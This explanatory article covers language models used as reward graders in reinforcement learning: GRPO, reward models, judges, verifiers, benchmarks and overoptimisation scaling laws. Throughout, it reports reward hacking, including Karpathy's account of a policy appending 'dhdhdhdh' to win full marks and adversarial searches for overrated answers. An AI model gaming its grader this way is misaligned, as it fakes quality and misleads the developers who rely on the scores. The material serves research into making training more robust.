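# Large language models as reward graders in reinforcement learning, and how the models they train exploit them

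## What it means to train a model on another model's scores

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that the network's parameters determine. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers generally use a program to score the answers when one can do it. No such program exists for much of what people ask of these models, so a second language model often scores the answers instead.

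The model being trained is called the policy, and the language model that scores its outputs is called the grader. Graders range from networks that output only a number to chat models that write out a verdict. All can score almost any text, but they also make mistakes. Training rewards the policy for whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs that it scores highly by mistake.

### The loop

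Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy answers every prompt, usually several times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ. The grader scores each answer. The algorithm then raises the probability of the better-scoring answers and lowers that of the worse ones, and the slightly changed policy goes on to the next batch. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent makes a long chain of moves in a changing environment. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that here an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, and the score applies to the whole answer.

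In a small experiment reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a language model's verdict as the only reward. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, and a run lasted 300 steps, so the grader judged 76,800 answers per run. In this kind of training, the policy never receives an example answer to copy, so it learns what counts as good only from the score.

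### Why programs and people cannot do all the scoring

Mathematics and code are easy to score because a rule can often check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models partly on problems with a known final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the policy must put its answer in a box so that a simple rule can compare it with the right one. For programming problems, a compiler runs the policy's code against a fixed set of test cases. An earlier report from the company, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), recommends such rules wherever they apply because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Training on them can also continue for a long time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based scores alone, trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

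No comparable rule exists for an essay. Two good essays on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program can't grade them by matching them to a reference answer. Medical advice is even harder to grade. The quality of a reply to someone with chest pain depends on what it leaves out, how urgent it sounds and whether the person can follow it, and a program that looks for keywords would pass many dangerous replies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same point in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, asking how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a trained model to score creative writing.

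People could judge all of these, but not at the speed of training. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run produced 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in roughly 198 hours. Human markers would have had to grade seven answers a second, day and night, and some answers were tens of thousands of tokens long. At a minute per answer, the marking would take more than forty years of full-time work. People couldn't mark the answers in advance either, because each step's answers come from a policy produced by the step before. So human judgment, where developers use it, mostly enters once, as a limited set of examples or instructions that the grader then works from on its own.

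### The objective

If the score were the only thing that mattered, the algorithm would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however strange. The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from the starting point. In the form that Lambert gives, training looks for the policy π that will

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, r(x, y) is the grader's score, and E means the average over prompts and answers. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the frozen copy, and β is a number, chosen by the developer, that sets the price of moving. In words: earn the highest average score possible, less a penalty for no longer writing like the model you started from.

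For a single prompt the divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

that is, of how much more probable each answer is now than it was at the start, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the starting model would have written a certain answer one time in a million, and the policy now writes it every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. With β at 0.01 the penalty is 0.14, and if a full mark is worth 1, the change pays handsomely. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 1.38 and the change costs more than it earns.

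The penalty is the same for a brilliant answer as for a string of nonsense if the starting model was equally unlikely to write either, so a developer who raises β to keep out nonsense also holds back real improvement. Lambert describes the KL penalty as still the most popular restraint in 2026, but its use varies. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using a coefficient of only 0.001 and replacing the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resets the measured drift to zero. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty.

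### One step of GRPO

Both of those projects used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of an answer, which sets how strongly the update reinforces it, is

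advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take a group of eight answers that a grader marks 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and suppose it accepts only one. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, about 2.5. Each of the seven rejected answers has (0 − 0.125) / 0.354, about −0.35. If the grader accepts six of the eight, the same mark of 1 is worth far less:

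| Accepted, of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

For a group of eight answers marked 0 or 1, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as √(7(1 − q) / (8q)), where q is the share accepted. The 7 comes from the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven. An implementation that divides by eight gives 2.65 and 0.58 for the first and last rows. When the grader accepts all eight answers, or none, every score equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

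The algorithm then applies the same advantage to every token of the answer, because a single score for the whole answer cannot show which sentence deserved it. A positive advantage makes every token more probable in its context, and a negative one makes every token less probable. GRPO also clips the update. In the settings that Lyu and colleagues used, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is 28% higher than when the policy wrote the answer. Clipping limits a single step but not the total change over many steps, which the KL penalty limits if there is one.

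The arithmetic is the same whether or not the grader is right. Suppose the prompt is hard, seven of the eight answers are genuine attempts that fail and score 0, and the eighth is worthless but is given a score of 1. The worthless answer has an advantage of 2.47, and the genuine attempts have −0.35 each. On similar prompts, the policy is then a little more likely to write that kind of worthless answer, and the grader is likely to accept it again, which reinforces it further. If the grader only marked exams, an occasional error would do occasional harm, but in training the same error can teach the policy to keep producing the answers that trigger it.

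### When the score and the quality part ways

The policy trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. To check how well the proxy tracks that quality, researchers need a better measure, called the gold standard, that is kept out of training. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compared the policy's boxed answer with the correct one. The program agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 answers, and in the other five the policy had given the right answer but not boxed it.

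The researchers could measure the grader's failures cleanly because they chose a task that doesn't need a language model as grader. For essays or medical advice, the gold standard has to be something like a panel of experts or a stronger model, which is slower or more expensive than the grader and also fallible. Experiments on these tasks are closer to how language model graders are used in practice, but their results are harder to interpret.

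Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise true quality, or that lower it. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward is still rising while the gold standard is falling. The two often occur together, but a policy can hack its reward before overoptimisation begins. If it learns to pad its answers because the grader gives longer answers higher scores, it is hacking its reward even if the answers are also improving for other reasons. Overoptimisation begins only when the net effect on quality turns negative. According to Lambert, quality typically improves along with the proxy at first and then declines. He also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at earning high scores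 from the grader on new prompts too. Training on more prompts does not solve the problem, because the flaw is in the measure itself.

When DeepSeek's developers trained a policy on a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. Codeforces is an indirect gold standard here, since it measures programming and not helpfulness, but the developers took the divergence as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in response, they did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and that in the final stage of training they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

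### Karpathy's claim

In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, why developers do not reward a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. Karpathy replied that many laboratories are trying to do this with language models as judges, but that these judges are "giant things with billions of parameters" and can be gamed. He said a policy trained against one is "almost guaranteed" to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that the judge gets badly wrong. He thought such training may therefore work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

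Karpathy and his colleagues were training a policy to solve mathematics problems, with a language model judging each solution. Training went well for a while, and then the reward jumped to its maximum, which implied that the policy was solving every problem. The solutions actually began with a line or two of sensible arithmetic, followed by "dhdhdhdh", and the judge assigned this string a 100% probability of being right. Karpathy's explanation was that the judge had never seen anything like the string in its own training, so it was only extrapolating. He thought that retraining the judge on the string would not solve the problem, because the new judge would have adversarial examples of its own.

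The story fits how the training loop works. If an ending gets full marks whatever comes before it, it scores higher than genuine attempts at hard problems, and each update makes it more common. The whole answer shares one score, so the sensible opening lines get the same credit as the nonsense, and training doesn't discourage them. But the story is still an anecdote, and Karpathy didn't give the model, the date or the number of steps. He said the episode was "probably public" but didn't point to a paper, and there are no published data to check it against.

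The step counts also call for caution. Fourteen months earlier, in *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy had made nearly the same argument about reward models. He again cited their billions of parameters, and his example was a policy that answers "The the the the the the". But there he put the limit at a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He may think that prompted judges fail much sooner than reward models do, or he may have meant both figures loosely. The amount of training in a step also varies. Twenty steps amount to 5,120 answers in Lyu and colleagues' runs and 10,240 in those of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also used a learning rate three times as high.

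Karpathy's remark also makes two claims, that training will soon find errors in a language model used as a grader, and that the grader has these errors because it is so large. The first could be true even if the second is false. The "dhdhdhdh" episode, if it happened as he told it, supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second, because it involved only one grader. Only a comparison of graders of different sizes could show whether training would take more or less time to exploit a smaller one.

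## How a language model is made to give a reward

Developers build language model graders in several ways, though Karpathy spoke of these judges as if they were all alike. Language models ordinarily output text, but the training algorithm needs one number for each answer. How developers get that number determines what the grader costs to run and how much of its assessment reaches the policy.

### The scalar reward model

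The conventional method replaces the network's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, such as 2.0.

Developers have no true scores to train it on. They have pairs: for each prompt, a person or another model has compared two answers and marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. To get scores out of such marks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it as

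P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. Then e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^0.5 is 1.65, so the probability that a rater chooses A is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. The training loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training corrects the scores about four and a half times as strongly, because the size of the correction is one minus that probability (0.82 instead of 0.18).

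The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and a 2.0 on one prompt may be better or worse than a 2.0 on another. This is not a problem in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean.

The difference between the two scores reflects how consistently raters choose A, not how much better A is. If 82% of raters choose A, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.5 higher, whether they found A slightly tidier or thought B's advice would seriously harm someone. If every rater chooses A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Developers usually train on the pairs only once to avoid overfitting, though eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues list were trained on them twice.

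A reward model uses about the least compute of any grader its size, because it reads the answer in one pass and generates no text. Its training labels contain very little information. A rater may reject an answer because of a wrong date in the third paragraph, but the label doesn't record why. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other pairs, and if the chosen answers also tend to be longer or more confident, it can lower its loss by rewarding those features too.

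### The judge that gives a mark

A judge is a language model that keeps its ordinary text output. Developers give it written instructions, the user's prompt and the policy's answer, and it writes an assessment. The judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. Their instructions covered accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and whether the answer did exactly what the user asked.

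An ordinary chat model can act as a judge without further training, though not necessarily a good one. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold standard and measured how closely smaller judges agreed with it. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, reached 42 when scoring without reasoning first. After fine-tuning on the larger model's scores for about 164,000 examples, it reached 88.

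Ten possible marks are not many. If a judge gives all eight answers in a group a 7, GRPO learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues therefore don't use the mark that the judge writes. They take the probability that the judge assigns to each possible mark, rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute the average:

expected score = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs from 0 to 9. Here is how it works for two answers:

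| Mark | Probability for answer A | Probability for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Expected score** | **7.1** | **7.3** |

The most probable mark is 7 for both, but the expected scores differ, and the policy can learn from the difference. Even a small difference can have a large effect in GRPO, because the algorithm divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four answers in a group score 7.1 and the other four 7.3, their advantages are −0.94 and 0.94, the same as if the judge had failed the first four and passed the others. This helps when the gap of 0.2 reflects a real difference in quality, but GRPO magnifies the gap just as much when it comes from an accident of wording.

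The expected score also doesn't show how widely the judge's probability is spread across the possible scores. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 5 and 9 gives an expected score of 7, and so does one that puts all of it on 7.

A judge that writes only a digit takes little more compute to run than a reward model of the same size. A judge that reasons before it marks takes far more, because it writes the reasoning token by token. The most thorough judges that Liu and colleagues trained from an 8-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning on answers limited to 2,048 tokens. To train a policy, they used four machines with eight GPUs each, and four more machines just to run the reasoning judge. The policy receives none of that reasoning, even if the judge has found the exact sentence that is wrong.

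### The pairwise judge

A judge can also read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn such choices into rewards, Liu and colleagues compared the answers in a GRPO group with one another and gave each answer its win rate:

reward = number of other answers it beats / (group size − 1)

In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71.

A judge that compares every pair of answers needs 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen, whereas a judge that scores answers singly needs only eight or sixteen assessments. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel out any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, doubles the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they didn't attempt larger experiments with it.

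Win rates also don't measure absolute quality. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are. The average reward therefore stays flat during training, even if the policy is improving quickly. To see any progress, Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

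Because pairwise comparison has no absolute standard, it can reward a bad answer for beating worse ones. Suppose all eight answers in a group are worthless. A judge that scores each answer separately may give them all a 0, and the group then drops out of the update. A pairwise judge has to pick a winner in every comparison. If its choices form a consistent ranking, the top answer has a win rate of 1 and an advantage of 1.43, the same as the best of eight excellent answers would have. The policy then learns whatever minor feature made that answer win.

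### The verifier with a reference answer

Grading is simpler when the right answer is already known, because the grader only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Rules can often do this, as they did for DeepSeek-R1, but they miss some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based programs on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were right, but on average the programs rejected 14% of correct answers. Rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, for example, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. On a set of general science questions, one program recognised only 47% of the correct answers. The programs also missed more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem may grow as policies improve.

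A language model used as a verifier can handle many of these cases. It reads the reference answer and the policy's answer, often with the question, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". A discriminative verifier gives its verdict immediately. A generative verifier first writes out its reasoning, for example by converting one expression into the other, which takes more compute, as it does for a reasoning judge.

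Huang and colleagues compared several verifiers on the hard cases, the answers that a rule-based program had not accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

| Verifier | Form | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not trained as a verifier | Generative | 0.79 | 0.59 |
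| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | Discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | Discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | Generative | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The smallest trained verifier, which writes no reasoning, did about as well as an untrained model fourteen times its size that writes out its reasoning. Even the best verifiers had a precision of 0.90 on these cases, so one in ten answers they accepted was wrong.

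Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid grader in which a rule-based program checks every answer and a language model checks only those the program rejects. Precision stayed above 98%, and recall rose by about three points. Training took 25.7% longer than with rules alone, and the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks instead of 55.0%.

A verdict contains only one bit of information. An answer that is right until its last line scores 0, the same as a blank page, and a lucky guess scores 1. This kind of verifier also needs a reference answer, so it is of little use for grading essays.

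### What laboratories report

Large developers combine these methods. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used neural reward models for helpfulness but not for reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses scalar reward models. It still describes rules and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it uses what it calls a generative reward model. This report calls such a model a judge because it evaluates answers by writing text. DeepSeek's judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria.

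In DeepSeek's V4 models, the policy grades its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to grade. The grader is therefore as large as the policy, with 1.6 trillion parameters in the larger of the two models. DeepSeek says the scores are highly robust and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But if the network gets a fact wrong when it writes an answer, it may well accept the same mistake when it grades one.

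Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, describes a similar split in its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Rules score tasks with a checkable outcome, and judges score general tasks on qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and the look of anything the model designs. Moonshot also adds judges to checkable rewards, so that when the model works as a coding agent, for instance, a judge can rate aspects of the work that the checks don't cover. An older Kimi model acts as the verifier for a set of visual puzzles. The company uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, and gives reward hacking as one reason.

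Written criteria have become common beyond these two companies. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes them as a recent trend and cites judges such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 that write their own criteria before assessing an answer. Model feedback is older. Liu and colleagues trace it to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and also cite Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who used reasoning models as judges in safety training in 2024.

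### Testing a grader before training

Developers normally test a grader on a fixed set of answers whose quality they already know. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of the domains, the grader scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is right, and passes if it scores that one highest, so guessing would give 25%. A wrong answer may contain a subtle factual error, go off topic, or break an instruction such as to answer without the letter u.

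The sixth domain has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise, training might push the policy more strongly toward saying "red" than away from saying "brown".

The highest overall score that Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%, from a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, scored 79.5% as a judge. The results varied by skill, with Gemini better at mathematics (90% against 78%) and worse at spotting answers that had drifted off the question (81% against 98%).

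A grader's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicts how well it can choose among ready-made answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 graders each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Benchmark scores are much more weakly linked to results in training. The same researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers did worse than these, because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy or trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend using a reward model from the same lineage as the policy,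 which would support DeepSeek's decision to have the policy grade itself, if the finding also applies to judges. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for training but not sufficient. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer results in training.

Even these training experiments don't show how long a policy can be trained against a grader before it gets worse. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best version of the policy from any point in training, so a reward model that improved the policy for a while and then ruined it would do as well as one that never ruined it. This is reasonable if developers can tell when to stop training.

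A fixed test can't show this either, because its answers don't depend on the grader. People and 20 existing models wrote the answers in RewardBench 2. They weren't trying to get a high score from the grader being tested, and they would be unlikely to write something like Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh". A policy in training keeps changing in whatever way raises its score, so it may soon write answers unlike any in the test.

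In two of the experiments above, fine-tuning improved a grader's test results, but policies still learned to exploit it. Fine-tuning raised the agreement of Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge with the gold standard from 42 to 88, yet every policy they trained with judges that grade without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model in their hybrid verifier, and on the hard cases its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy learned to exploit the improved verifier, and its best average on the mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original verifier.

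The reward models at the top of the original RewardBench were also easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) chose three of them, the largest with 340 billion parameters, and trained a separate policy against each to find answers it would overrate. The policies succeeded more than 80% of the time. Until then, they write, the only reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness had been to train a policy on it and see how long it took before reward hacking appeared. People may have to judge whether the policy has become worse, which is expensive, and they can easily miss a small decline.

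## How far a policy can be trained before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how a policy gets worse as it trains against a grader. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could score as many answers as they liked at low cost. Their models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but later work on overoptimisation still starts from the curves they measured.

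### A gold standard made from a model

The gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the proxies, while the gold model scored the policy's answers without influencing the training.

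They optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of outputs away from the starting policy's by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

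One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and a tornado highest among 100. The proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy ranked a pothole highest, and the gold model also scored it above the sponge, at 0.55, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a better model. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

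### The two curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell, and the shape was regular enough to fit with a formula. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward at zero. The gold reward is then

best-of-n sampling:  R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β come from fitting the curve and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

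The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gold reward is βd. The gain falls to zero when α = β log d, or d = exp(α/β). This distance is always e times the distance at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

This example uses the illustrative values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 and measures gold reward in standard deviations of the gold model's scores.

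| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| 20 (peak) | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.42 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%. But stopping too early can lose no more than the gain, while training for too long can also make the policy worse than the original.

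Quality also falls sooner in training than the KL figures would lead one to expect. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

These KL figures can't be compared between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same decline in quality. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

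### What moves the peak

For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore gave a later and higher peak, the opposite of what Karpathy's remark about billions of parameters would suggest. The peak is sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain there from 0.90 to 1.55. For best-of-n sampling, both α and β changed with the proxy's size.

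Gao and colleagues connect α and β with two kinds of error. Some of any high score is luck, as it is for the top scorer in an exam, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, and they interpret α as reflecting this. Simple random noise of this kind can slow the rise in quality but cannot make quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping, and β reflects how badly rules like "longer is better" fail.

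More training data for the proxy also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference. The policy's size mattered less than the researchers had expected, though they tried only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

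They also used the formula to estimate what would happen if developers stopped k times during training to collect fresh comparisons and build a new reward model. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, the gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This result is calculated, not measured, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for large k.

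They found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain more than

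σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. In this model the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so a policy that moves further can't find better ones except by luck. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful budget and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

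Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M for 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for a gain proportional to M. The square root's advantage over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. But the experiment selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so developers can't take a KL limit for it directly from these results.

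The peak also appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods to train policies to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a loose KL limit did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n law, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

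### When the errors have heavy tails

All these curves use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A KL penalty assumes that a policy close to that point can't go badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail when the grader's error is heavy-tailed. They treat the grader's score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

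Suppose that, for any large t, the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of writing an answer overrated by more than t points. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it writes one of these answers once in every t answers. This raises the average score by at least about 1, because one answer in t is overrated by at least t points. Average quality hardly changes, because the other answers are the same as before. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.013 if t is 1,000, and 0.00003 if t is a million. With a large enough t, the increase in score outweighs any KL penalty.

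The trick doesn't work when the error is light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 1 however large t becomes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of these conditions must not have held in their experiment. Kwa and colleagues think it was independence, because the answers that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad.

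Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran a directed search for text that the larger model would overrate. A chat model would write the best text they found with a probability of about e^(−1340). Using that text in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the reward hacking that researchers usually see, though two models and one search method aren't enough to rule them out.

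Judges that score from 0 to 9 and verifiers that output yes or no can't have heavy tails in this sense, because their scores have a maximum. A KL penalty can still fail with them simply because it is too small to outweigh the maximum score.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given distance from the initial policy but did not change the gold reward, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

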